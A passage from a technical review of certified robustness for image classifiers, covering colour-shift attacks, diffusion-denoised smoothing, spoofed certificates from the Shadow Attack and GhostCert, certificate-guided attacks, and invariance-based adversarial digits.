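Colour changes can also affect the whole picture and leave its subject recognisable. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) introduced an attack that uses such changes. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for checking attacks with human raters, lists it as the first unrestricted attack based on colour. The attack represents each pixel by its hue (the position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how vivid the colour is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue levels). It shifts the hue of every pixel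 by one random amount and the saturation by another, and leaves the value unchanged. If the classifier still gives the right label, the attack draws new shifts, up to 1,000 times, and gradually allows larger changes in saturation.

Changing the hue of even a muted colour changes the pixel values a lot. Turning a dull red of (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) into a dull green of (0.4, 0.6, 0.4) keeps the HSV value at 0.6 and changes two of the three channels by 0.2. Across a 32 by 32 image of that red, the change has an L2 size of about 9 and an L∞ size more than six times the usual radius of 8/255.

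The attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first attempt, which changes only the hue, was enough for more than 14% of images. A network with L∞ adversarial training fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, so its robustness to small pixel changes gave almost no protection. Adding colour-shifted images to the ordinary network's training set raised its accuracy under attack to 69.1%, and its accuracy on unchanged images was 89.9%. Hosseini and Poovendran chose colour because people tend to name objects by shape. They relied on their own judgement that the objects were recognisable and did not use a panel of raters.

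None of these networks had a certificate. The closest measurement on certified classifiers comes from Sun and colleagues' second set of corruptions, which includes a lens fault that shifts the colours relative to one another. It reduced the noise-trained classifier's average certified radius from 0.461 to 0.269, and FourierMix with consistency raised it to 0.406. Nobody searched for the worst colours in that test, so it probably understates what an attacker could do.

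A classifier that uses only the value of each pixel is provably immune to this attack, because the shift leaves its input unchanged. However, it loses all information about colour, and the guarantee would not extend to other ways of recolouring. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes several later attacks, including ColorFool, which finds the regions where people are sensitive to colour and recolours the picture in a different colour space.

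### Newer training methods and denoisers

Training methods since FourierMix have raised average certified radii further but have helped little in fog. Confidence-aware training concentrates on the worst noise patterns for images that the network already labels reliably. Its average certified radius on CIFAR-10-C was 0.475, the highest of seven methods in the same test, compared with 0.343 for plain noise training. But it correctly labelled fewer foggy photographs than plain noise training (51.4% against 52.4%) and fewer low-contrast ones (37.8% against 39.4%). Under these two corruptions, the average radius rose only because radii grew on images that the classifier got right. Sun, Mao and colleagues warn about this bias. They found that the leading training methods do worse than plain noise training on hard images, and they recommend reporting the distribution of winning vote shares over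 the test set instead of one average.

Denoisers have brought larger gains on clean photographs. A diffusion model estimates and removes the noise from each noisy copy, and an ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned copy. The proof still holds because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier. The classifier no longer has to work on very noisy pictures, so a defender can start from a strong network that someone else has trained.

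Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) improved this design in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. The "covariate shift" in the title refers to the denoiser's errors, not to weather. These errors leave the cleaned copy somewhat different from the original photograph. The researchers searched for noise patterns that made the errors as confusing as possible for the classifier, then trained it on the results. On 100 ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 was 74%, compared with 68% after training on randomly chosen noise and 62% with no extra training. At a radius of 3.0, the corresponding figures were 29%, 22% and 13%.

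These figures come from standard test photographs, so they don't show whether denoising closes the gap in fog. The main results in two earlier papers on denoisers, *DiffSmooth* (2023) and *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023), are also for standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. Denoising might help in fog, because it would let defenders use the uncertified networks that already recognise foggy photographs well. But the denoiser has to recover a faint picture from noise of the usual strength, and it may add detail that was never there. It also cannot increase the distances between low-contrast photographs, and those distances limit the radius of any correct certificate.

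## Misclassified images that receive large certificates

Researchers who test a certified classifier usually start with a photograph whose true label they know, and draw the certified ball around it. A classifier in use receives images from strangers, some of whom may have altered them, and nobody has checked the true labels. It can only draw the ball around the image it receives. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the system tries to certify each incoming image at a chosen radius, acts on the predicted label if it succeeds, and abstains if it fails.

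An attacker can defeat this procedure by obtaining a spoofed certificate, which is a valid certificate for a wrong label. In attacks on PatchCleanser, He and colleagues often obtained one using scattered stickers.

### From one ball to another

The procedure works against an attacker who stays within the radius, because the original image is then inside the ball around the altered one and gets the same label. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove that, under this limit, a classifier that abstains whenever it cannot certify an image never labels an adversarial example. They count an image as adversarial only if its label differs from the original's. If the classifier was already wrong about the original, a certificate guarantees that nearby images get the same wrong label.

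The theorem does not guarantee that the label stays the same if an attacker moves the image further than the radius. The only constraint is that two certified balls with different labels cannot overlap, since an image in both would need two labels. An attacker therefore has to move a correctly labelled image with a radius of 0.47 by at least 1.12 to turn it into a mislabelled one with a radius of 0.65.

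A defender can make this harder by demanding a larger radius, but only to a limited extent. At σ = 0.5, randomized smoothing certifies a radius of at most about 1.9, so an original and an altered image that both had the largest radius could be as little as 3.8 apart in L2 distance. A change of that size can be about as slight as brightening a 224 by 224 colour photograph by 1%.

### The Shadow Attack

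Ghiasi and colleagues designed the Shadow Attack to produce wrong labels with large certificates, which they believed nobody had tried before. An ordinary adversarial example often lies just across the boundary between two classes, where the classifier's vote over noisy copies of the image is close, so the classifier gives it a small certified radius or abstains. The Shadow Attack has to push the image far enough into the wrong class that the classifier mislabels nearly all its noisy copies.

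The attack on a smoothed classifier makes 400 noisy copies of a photograph and adds the same change to each. Over 300 steps, it adjusts the change to raise the base classifier's average confidence across the copies in a chosen wrong label. It repeats this for other wrong labels and keeps the best result.

The attack does not limit the norm of the change but uses three penalties to keep it inconspicuous. One penalty grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels of the change, which keeps it smooth. Another grows with the average change in each colour channel, which prevents strong overall shifts. The last grows when red, green and blue change by different amounts, so the attack mostly lightens or darkens parts of the picture. In a stricter version, all three channels must change equally.

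Smooth changes can be large because the L2 norm depends only on how much each value changes, not on how the changes are arranged. For example, a shadow across a 32 by 32 colour photograph might deepen steadily from 0 at the left edge to 0.1 at the right. Its L2 norm is about 3.2, yet neighbouring pixels of the shadow differ by only about 0.003. Random speckle with the same L2 norm would make many neighbouring pixels differ by about 0.12. The speckle looks like grain, while the shadow looks like uneven lighting. Smooth changes are probably also more effective against randomized smoothing, which is less robust to broad changes such as fog than to fine ones.

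In one example, the attack made a smoothed ImageNet classifier label a black swan as a hook and give that label a large certificate. When the attack could change the three colour channels differently, it found an adversarial example for every test photograph on which the classifier had not abstained. When it had to change them equally, it succeeded on 98.5%. Ghiasi and colleagues use sample pictures to illustrate how natural the results look, but did not test this with human raters.

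The table gives the mean certified radius of natural photographs and of attacked ones.

| Images and noise level | Natural | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

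The claim by Ghiasi and colleagues that attacked images get larger radii on average does not hold for ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. They tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes for each ImageNet photograph because a full search would have taken too long, so a more thorough attack might have reached larger radii.

These results make it hard to choose a radius that separates natural images from attacked ones. Suppose a defender uses σ = 0.5 and accepts only images with a radius of at least 0.5. If the radii in each group roughly follow a bell curve with the reported mean and spread, this rule would accept about 45% of natural CIFAR-10 photographs and 86% of attacked ones. On ImageNet, it would accept about 69% of natural photographs and just over 25% of attacked ones.

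Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked a classifier trained with SmoothAdv, a stronger training method, and the problem remained. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the mean certified radius was 0.60 for natural photographs and 0.65 for attacked ones.

### Spoofing certificates that involve no sampling

The Shadow Attack also works on CROWN-IBP networks, which compute their certificates from bounds on the network's outputs instead of a vote. Training adjusts the network so that these bounds prove the correct label by a wide margin. The attack uses the same measure to look for changes to an image that make the bounds prove a wrong label.

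The change can again be small in absolute terms. If a photograph and its attacked version are certified for different labels at an L∞ radius of 2/255, at least one pixel value must have changed by more than 4/255, which is less than 2% of the pixel range.

Ghiasi and colleagues attacked 17 CIFAR-10 networks at each of two radii. The table gives averages over the networks, converted from the error rates in their paper.

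| Certified radius and networks | Natural images with a certificate for the right label | Attacked images with a certificate for a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255, nine small networks | 42.5% | 46.1% |
| 2/255, eight large networks | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| 8/255, nine small networks | 27.9% | 33.1% |
| 8/255, eight large networks | 28.8% | 32.7% |

For attacked images at 2/255, the paper's text gives a figure of roughly 15%, but its table of results implies about 50%. On average, an attacked image was slightly more likely to get a certificate for a wrong label than a natural image was to get one for the right label. When the attack aimed only for a wrong label and not also for a certificate, its error rate (the share of attacked images without a spoofed certificate) was roughly 50% higher.

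### GhostCert

The Shadow Attack makes large changes, with L2 sizes of about 13 in two ImageNet examples. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025) asked whether much smaller changes would also work. Their attack, GhostCert, limits the L2 size of the change to 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 and changes only the parts of the image that most influence the classifier.

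GhostCert first uses the Segment Anything Model to divide the photograph into regions along natural outlines. It keeps the five regions that best overlap a map of the pixels that most influence the classifier's answer. It then develops a change to the photograph step by step, using noisy copies, to make a wrong label more likely. After each step, it rescales the change to the permitted size and removes any part of the change outside the chosen regions. The attacker needs full access to the classifier's network and must know the noise level.

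In the two examples, the original photographs had certified radii of 0.40 and 0.58. GhostCert produced wrong labels with a radius of 1.23 for both, using changes of size 4 and 6. The Shadow Attack reached radii of 1.14 and 1.23. A radius of 1.23 is the largest that 1,000 noisy copies can certify at σ = 0.5. If σ was 0.5 in these examples, all 1,000 copies of each image with that radius got the wrong label.

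Vo and colleagues tested three smoothed ImageNet classifiers: a single network, an ensemble that averages the outputs of three networks, and DensePure, which cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model before a transformer labels it. For each classifier and noise level, they attacked 100 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly and certified. They compared GhostCert with the original Shadow Attack and with a version of that attack limited to the same sizes of change as GhostCert.

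Against the single network, GhostCert succeeded more often than both versions of the Shadow Attack at every noise level. Against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, its success rate was close to 100% when any wrong label counted as a success, while the Shadow Attack levelled off at about 40%. When the attack had to produce one chosen wrong label, GhostCert exceeded 80% and the Shadow Attack barely passed 20%. Both attacks did worse at higher noise levels. Against DensePure at σ = 0.25, GhostCert's success rate ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the size of the change, compared with 30% to 65% for the Shadow Attack. Vo and colleagues still judge DensePure's denoising approach the most effective of the three defences.

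The spoofed certificates were often as large as the genuine ones. Against the single network, when any wrong label counted as a success, their average radius approached or exceeded that of the original photographs. The same was true against the ensemble at σ = 0.5, but at σ = 1.0 the spoofed radii were smaller than the originals. Against DensePure, GhostCert's radii were similar to the Shadow Attack's or slightly smaller.

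In a smaller test on 20 photographs, success against the ensemble at σ = 0.5 depended on the size of the change and the area it could cover.

| Area the attack could change | Any wrong label, size 2 | Any wrong label, size 10 | Chosen label, size 2 | Chosen label, size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five most influential regions | 35% | 90% | 0% | 30% |
| Five random regions | 10% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
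| Random half of all pixels | 33% | 90% | 0% | 5% |

When any wrong label counted as a success, a random half of the pixels worked about as well as the chosen regions, probably because scattered pixels always cover part of the main object. The choice of regions mattered more when the attacker wanted a particular label. The test used only 20 photographs, so a 30% success rate means six successes.

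### Abstentions counted as successes

The success rates for "any wrong label" probably overstate how often GhostCert obtained a certificate. The paper's main text defines success here as misclassification, but the appendix counts every image that the classifier does not certify with its original label. That includes abstentions, which give the user no label and no certificate.

When Vo and colleagues attacked the single network to produce a chosen label at σ = 0.5, a change of size 2 made the classifier abstain on 84 of the 100 photographs. It abstained on 68 at size 4, 52 at size 6, 38 at size 8 and 45 at size 10. At σ = 0.25, it never abstained on more than 20. They do not report abstentions for attacks that accept any wrong label, so the figures near 100% are best read as upper limits on the rate of spoofed certificates, which could be much lower. The figure of more than 80% for a chosen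 label is more reliable, because those attacks succeed only if the classifier certifies the chosen label.

Forcing the classifier to abstain does not mislead anyone about the label, but it is still useful to an attacker who wants to disable the classifier. Vo and colleagues report it separately as a denial-of-service attack.

### How natural the images look

Vo and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose the more natural-looking image from pairs made by GhostCert and the Shadow Attack. Each set of ten pairs included one with an obvious manipulation, to identify workers answering at random. Workers chose the GhostCert image 74% of the time at size 2, 69% at size 4, 58% at size 6, 60% at size 8 and 62% at size 10, where guessing would give 50%.

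The study supports the claim that GhostCert's images look more natural than the Shadow Attack's, by a modest margin for the larger changes. It does not show that people overlook the changes, because no worker compared an attacked photograph with the original. The workers also did not name the objects, so we cannot tell from the study whether the attacked images kept their true labels, though the changes are probably too small to alter them. Even if a change of size 10 covered only a quarter of a 224 by 224 photograph, it would typically move each pixel value there by about 0.05.

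### What a certificate reveals about an attack

In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues state the general argument as a theorem. Correctly labelled and mislabelled images can both receive certificates, so a certificate does not show whether someone has attacked the image. They conclude that only the absence of a certificate gives a user reliable information. They also warn that certificates may make a classifier appear secure, leading users to neglect other protections.

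The theorem correctly describes what a certificate proves, and the spoofing experiments provide real examples, but certificates can still carry statistical evidence about whether an image was attacked. At σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, a large radius was less common among images from the Shadow Attack than among natural ones, so it was some evidence that this attack had not occurred. Cullen and colleagues accept that attacked images may tend to have smaller radii, but note that no theory supports this as a rule. On CIFAR-10 the pattern was reversed, and GhostCert often matched the original radii on ImageNet too. A defender therefore can't rely on the radius to detect attacks, because the pattern depends on which attack the attacker chooses.

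Suppose that 100 of 10,000 incoming images are attacked and that the CROWN-IBP rates for the large networks at 2/255 apply. The 9,900 natural images yield about 4,560 certificates for the right label, and the 100 attacked images yield about 50 for a wrong one. Attacked images are 1% of all the images and about 1.1% of those with these certificates, so in this case a certificate gives the user almost no evidence about whether an image was attacked.

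A common reply to this criticism is that certified accuracy, which researchers measure on labelled test images, was never meant to test single inputs. Mangal and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, it is a lower limit on accuracy for images from the same source under any attack within the radius. The proof assumes that the true label does not change within the radius. Spoofed certificates do not contradict this result, because the attacks that produce them go beyond the radius.

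The reply holds for certified accuracy, but researchers also recommend certificates for single inputs. Mangal and colleagues argue for checking each image in use, and Zargarbashi and colleagues call this the standard use of a certificate, so Cullen and colleagues are criticising a use that researchers do propose. The two sides also agree on more than their titles suggest. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays the same if an attacker's changes stay within the certified radius, and Mangal and colleagues explicitly assume in their theorem that the changes stay within it.

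It remains disputed whether users will keep the limit in mind. Cullen and colleagues consider two objections to their warning: that partial protection is better than none, and that certificates are still a tool for specialists who know their limits. They answer that the word "guarantee" encourages false confidence, and that people without technical training will eventually rely on these systems. Their prediction is plausible, but they argue for it without measuring how users interpret certificates.

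Checking every input may soon become more common because it is starting to require less computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the slow certificate with a quick test, tuned on a sample of unlabelled images. On ImageNet this cut the work from 2,000 network runs per image to 51, and the test approved 56% of photographs, compared with 70% for the full procedure. The guarantee becomes an average one, under which at most 5% of future inputs will pass the test after an attack has changed their label. It covers only L2 changes of up to 0.14, while the smallest change GhostCert used was 2.

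### Attacks guided by certificates

Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers, citing their own earlier experiments in *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The attack in that paper skips the certified ball, because searching inside it is pointless. It computes the radius at the current image and jumps just outside the ball, in the direction that most reduces the winning label's lead. It repeats this until the label changes.

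The attack then uses spoofed certificates, which certify the wrong label, to make the change smaller and harder to notice. Suppose it has found a mislabelled image at a distance of 2.0 from the original, with a certified radius of 0.6. Every image within 0.6 of that one is mislabelled too, so the attack can move almost 0.6 back towards the original without checking the points on the way. If the radius at the new position is 0.3, it can move back almost another 0.3, to a distance of just over 1.1.

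The table compares this attack with PGD on smoothed classifiers at σ = 0.5. PGD is a standard attack that follows the slope of the network's error. The median change size includes only successful attacks.

| Images | Success, guided attack | Success, PGD | Median L2 size, guided attack | Median L2 size, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
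| ImageNet | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the guided attack made changes 7% to 10% smaller than PGD's and succeeded about as often. On ImageNet, its changes were much smaller than PGD's, but it failed more often. The changes may have been smaller partly because the attack succeeded mainly on images that were easier to attack. It took 4.5 seconds per ImageNet photograph, compared with 51 for PGD.

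Other researchers have used certificates to decide where to concentrate an attack. Qu, Li and Wang (2023), in *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models*, attacked networks that label every pixel of an image. They computed a certified radius for each pixel and put more effort into pixels with small radii. This reduced the share of correctly labelled pixels by up to 50% more than PGD did. Wang, Pang and Dong (2023), in *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, applied the same idea to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the users of a social network. Their attack concentrated on nodes whose labels were certified against the fewest added or removed connections.

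These experiments show that certificates contain information an attacker can use. They are weaker evidence that publishing certificates makes a system less secure, because both attacks in the comparison with PGD could use the network's gradients, and an attacker with that much access to a smoothed classifier can compute the radii without the owner's help. Qu and colleagues also calculated radii for networks whose owners had issued no certificates. Withholding a smoothed classifier's radius doesn't keep it secret, since anyone who knows σ and the vote shares can calculate it from the formula.

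Cullen and colleagues therefore advise owners to release only the predicted class. An attacker could still train a copy of the network and compute certificates on the copy, though this would take more work. They leave it to future work to test how much protection this secrecy would give.

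## A digit classifier certified to ignore changes that people see

Apart from false certificates, the failures so far involved images outside the certified ball around a correctly labelled original. A classifier can also be wrong about images inside the ball. If someone adds strokes to a handwritten three until people read it as an eight, the right answer becomes eight, but a certificate that covers the new image guarantees that the classifier will still answer three.

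The altered three is an invariance-based adversarial example, meaning an input altered so that its true label changes while the classifier's label stays the same. Most attacks in earlier sections produce sensitivity-based adversarial examples, where only the classifier's label changes. A certificate rules out sensitivity-based examples within its radius, but not invariance-based ones.

### From unlimited changes to changes inside the ball

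Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues introduced the term in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They built a network that can run backwards, so that every image corresponds to exactly one list of internal numbers. Some of these numbers are the scores for each class, and the network ignores the rest when it chooses a label. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards to get a picture. The picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. On ImageNet, all 1,000 probabilities matched. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect on an ordinary network that cannot run backwards.

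These changes could be of any size, so we can learn little about certificates from them. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) added a size limit and used an artificial task to show that a test for one kind of error can miss the other. The task is to tell apart two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The classifier measures the distance from the centre but ignores ten of the 500 coordinates. An invariance-based attack can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only those ten, and the classifier's label stays the same. A sensitivity-based attack can start with a point on the outer sphere and shift length from the measured coordinates into the ten ignored ones. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier now places it on the inner one. Invariance-based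 attacks fail on the outer sphere and sensitivity-based attacks fail on the inner one, so an evaluation needs both.

The main experiments on digits are in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines a successful attack as one where the classifier gives the changed image the same label as the original, people give it a different label, and the change is no larger than ε. Without the size limit, the task would be trivial, because one could attack an eight by finding some other digit that the classifier already mistakes for an eight.

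If the original image has a certificate of radius ε, the classifier's label is guaranteed to stay the same for any change within that radius. The attacker only has to find such a change that alters what people see, which requires knowing the radius but nothing about the network.

### What a limit of 0.4 allows

The largest radius commonly certified on MNIST digits is an L∞ distance of 0.4. If background pixels are 0 and ink pixels are 1, an attacker can raise every background pixel to 0.4 and lower every ink pixel to 0.6 at once, because the limit applies to each pixel separately.

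Suppose an attacker wants to turn one pure black-and-white digit into another at ε = 0.4. Pixels stay at 1 where both digits have ink and at 0 where both are blank. Strokes that belong only to the new digit rise to 0.4, a clearly visible grey on black. Strokes that belong only to the old digit fade to 0.6, so they are still brighter than the new ones. The attacker can make an old stroke less noticeable by raising the blank pixels around it to 0.4, which cuts its contrast with the background from 1 to 0.2. The easiest targets are therefore digits that contain most of the old digit's strokes, such as an eight made from a three or a four made from a one. The change is harder at ε = 0.3, because new strokes reach only 0.3 and old ones stay at 0.7 or above.

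Jacobsen and colleagues describe a very simple classifier that can be certified at this radius and still miss such changes. It rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before passing the image to a network. Rounding barely reduces accuracy on MNIST, because most pixel values are already close to 0 or 1. It also makes the classifier very robust in the L∞ norm. If the original pixels are all exactly 0 or 1, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the network's input. But rounding also erases new strokes that an attacker draws at 0.4 and restores old strokes that the attacker fades to 0.6. In one of the paper's examples, people see a one in the original and a four in the altered image, but the two images are identical after rounding.

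### How the test images were made

Tramèr and colleagues generated their images without using any classifier, mainly because human labels are expensive and they could then use the same images for every network. For each of 100 random test digits, their program searched the training set for a similar digit of another class. It could rotate each candidate by up to 20°, shift it by up to 6 of the image's 28 pixels, shear it by up to 20% and resize it by up to 50%. People should still see the same digit after these changes. For the L∞ attack, the researchers also chose the target classes, such as a four or a seven when the original was a one. The program then moved the original's pixel values towards those of the best match, within the limit of 0.3 or 0.4.

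A version for the L0 norm changed few pixels but could change them completely. It marked the pixels where the original and its match differed by more than half the range, grouped them into clusters, and tried every combination of clusters. For example, turning an eight into a three requires erasing the strokes on the left but not copying small differences at the bottom. A generative network scored how much each result looked like the new class, so no person had to inspect every combination. Successful images differed from the originals in 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average.

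One of the researchers also edited 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit, and tried to change the class of each.

### When people changed their answer

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. All the raters agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. An altered image counted as a success if at least 70% of raters gave it the same label and that label differed from the original label.

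| Images | Share whose human label changed |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0% |
| Automated, L0 | 55% |
| Automated, L∞ limit 0.3 | 21% |
| Hand-made, L∞ limit 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, L∞ limit 0.4 | 37% |
| Hand-made, L∞ limit 0.4 | 88% |

Some of these figures probably come from a looser rule. For the L0 attack, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 images with a new label, 34 with the original label and 18 without agreement. These add up to 107, but there were only 100 images. The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, which appears to describe the same ratings, gives 48, 34 and 18. For the L∞ attack at 0.3, the 2019 paper gives 14 changed labels in its text, although its table also gives 21%. The higher numbers may include every image for which the most common answer was a new label, even if fewer than 70% of raters chose that label. Tramèr and colleagues use that rule when they test the networks,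 and the 37% may also come from it. They state that the 88% meets the 70% rule.

The gap between 37% and 88% shows that the automated method misses most of the class changes that are possible at 0.4. The hand-made images are better evidence of what the ball contains, but with only 50 of them, chance alone could move the 88% figure by about ten percentage points.

### The certified network

The certified network in the experiment came from Zhang and colleagues, who developed CROWN-IBP, the method that combines interval bounds with a backward pass. Their large digit networks for ε = 0.4 mislabelled 2% to 3% of ordinary test digits. Between 12.1% and 12.7% of test digits lacked a certificate for the correct label, so the certified accuracy was at least 87%. A 200-step attack within the same limit caused errors on 9.5% to 10.4% of digits. Because the error rates from the proof and the attack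 were close, the networks' accuracy under attack seemed to be known to within about three percentage points.

Tramèr and colleagues ran one of these networks on all 100 of their automated images at 0.4, including those that people had not relabelled. The network gave 96% of them the label of the original digit, but its label matched the human label on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the hand-made images, its label matched the human label for six of the 50 (12%).

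To agree with people on a relabelled image, the network had to give a label other than the original, which it did on only four of the 100 images. It can therefore have agreed with people on at most four of the 37 relabelled images, or 11%. On the hand-made images, the network agreed with people 12% of the time, the same share on which people had kept the original label. Tramèr and colleagues describe 12% as no better than chance, since guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time. But the network wasn't guessing, because it almost always gave the label that its certificates require.

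The proof correctly shows that for at least 87% of test digits, every image within 0.4 of the digit gets that digit's label. The four images that got another label do not contradict this, because about 12% of test digits have no certificate for the correct label.

The claim that the network is at least 87% accurate under attack also assumes that every image in the ball belongs to the same class as its centre. Zhang and colleagues describe the share of digits without such a certificate as a guaranteed upper limit on the error rate under any L∞ change of that size. They count errors against the original test labels, so the limit holds only if those labels are still right after the change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls this a subtle assumption of the standard definition of robustness, and keeps it for the natural changes it studies, such as weather. People's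 answers show that the assumption is false for digits at ε = 0.4.

A better network could not have made the 87% claim true either. If a ball contains both a three and an eight, a classifier that gives the whole ball one label must be wrong about at least one of them. People relabelled 88% of the hand-made images, so if the sample is typical, at most about 12% of test digits could have a certificate at 0.4 that is right throughout the ball. A classifier that always agreed with people would read digits better than this network, but its certified accuracy at this radius would be at most about 12%, far below the network's 87%.

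Tramèr and colleagues call their result a break of the certified defence. That claim is more justified here than for generated digits or stickers, because these images satisfy the threat model that the defenders chose. The certificates are still correct, but on a cheque, such a digit could lead the recipient to read 800 where the bank's classifier reads 300.

### Undefended networks and robust ones

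To see whether the certified network's errors were unusual, Tramèr and colleagues also tested an undefended network and several robust ones without certificates. One of the robust networks, ABS, by Lukas Schott and colleagues, compares the image with a learned model of each digit. Binary ABS does the same after rounding the pixels to black or white. The table shows how often each network kept the original label under a standard L∞ attack, and how often it agreed with people on the images they had relabelled.

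| Network | Label kept, attack of 0.3 | Label kept, attack of 0.4 | Agreement with people, 0.3 | Agreement with people, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 0% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 77% | 60% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 92% | 7% | 0% | 16% |

At both limits, the undefended network was the easiest to fool with an ordinary attack and agreed with people most often. It also agreed with people most often on the L0 images, at 80%, compared with between 27% and 58% for the robust networks.

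For every network, agreement with people is no higher at 0.3 than at 0.4, even though the change is smaller. Tramèr and colleagues explain that once people have changed their answer, a smaller change is less likely to have changed the network's answer too.

The comparison at 0.3 is weak. It uses only 21 images, so the undefended network's 33% is seven images. The result also depends on which undefended network the researchers chose. The one in the 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues agreed with people on none of the L∞ images, so it did no better than the robust networks. On the L0 images it scored 54%, slightly below two of the robust networks.

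Tramèr and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment by keeping the network's design fixed. They adversarially trained a series of networks, with limits ranging from 0 to 0.4. The larger the limit, the less often the network agreed with people on the relabelled images. Even networks trained with a limit below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

The harm also extended to changes larger than those used in training, but the protection did not. A network trained at 0.2 kept the original label on only 6% of digits under an ordinary attack of 0.3, yet it was already worse than an undefended network on the relabelled images at 0.3 and 0.4. These networks had no certificates, so the series shows the effect of training for a larger limit. The certified network's result fits the same pattern.

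### Why a smaller radius is only a partial answer

Lowering the limit from 0.4 to 0.3, a standard radius for digits, does not remove the problem. People relabelled 26% of the hand-made images at 0.3. If that sample is typical, a classifier that always agreed with people could have a certified accuracy of at most about 74% at that radius, while Zhang and colleagues certified 93%. Certificates of 0.1 probably avoid most of the problem, since a new stroke at 0.1 would be barely visible next to ink at 0.9, but the study did not test hand-made images at that limit.

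The same radius also applies to every digit. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of classes were much easier to attack than others, so a radius that is safe for one digit may be too large for another.

Even a separate radius for each digit would not fully solve the problem. Sliding the idealised stroke from the section on rotations by one pixel is an L∞ change of 1, but people would still read the same digit. Adding a faint stroke is a change of only 0.4, but can turn a three into an eight. Any ball around the original three that includes the shifted three therefore also includes the eight. If the ball is small enough to exclude the eight, the classifier may still get the shifted three wrong. Tramèr and colleagues show that this happens whenever the distance measure places some image that people would assign to another class closer to the original than some image they would assign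 to the same class.

They also prove that finding a measure without this defect is as hard as the classification task itself. If a measure placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, a program could label every new image correctly by keeping one example of each digit and picking the nearest.

The experiments cover only handwritten digits, which Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples. They chose MNIST because it was the only image collection on which networks were robust to fairly large changes. They made the images to cause disagreement, so the 12% does not measure how well the network reads ordinary digits, on which its error rate was 2% to 3%. Deliberately difficult images are still the right test of a claim about every possible attack within a limit.

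### Training against both kinds of error

Jacobsen and colleagues, who introduced the term, also proposed the earliest repair. They blamed the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. They added a second classifier that predicts the class from the internal numbers the network does not use for its decision, and trained the network to make those predictions fail. This pushes information about the class into the scores that decide the label.

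To test the new objective, they gave every training digit an extra pixel whose position revealed its class, then removed the pixel at test time. An ordinary network that relied on the pixel mislabelled 73.8% of the test digits. Their reversible network mislabelled 57.1% with the usual training and 34.7% with the new objective. The new objective therefore reduced reliance on a shortcut, but they did not report how the network performed against sensitivity-based attacks.

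Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training. For each digit, they applied L∞ noise to ten randomly moved copies and trained on the most damaging result. The networks agreed with people more often than those trained on noise alone, but with large noise limits they still did worse than an undefended network.

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) made the most direct attempt to train against both errors. They used the automated method to make 500 altered digits and asked ten people to label them. They then trained digit networks on these images, on ordinary adversarial examples with a limit of 0.3, or on both. They tested the networks on 100 hand-made images published by Tramèr and colleagues. The certified network's 12% score came from a smaller set of 50, so the percentages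 are not directly comparable.

| Training | Unchanged digits | Under L∞ attack of 0.3 | Agreement on hand-made images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits with automatic labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
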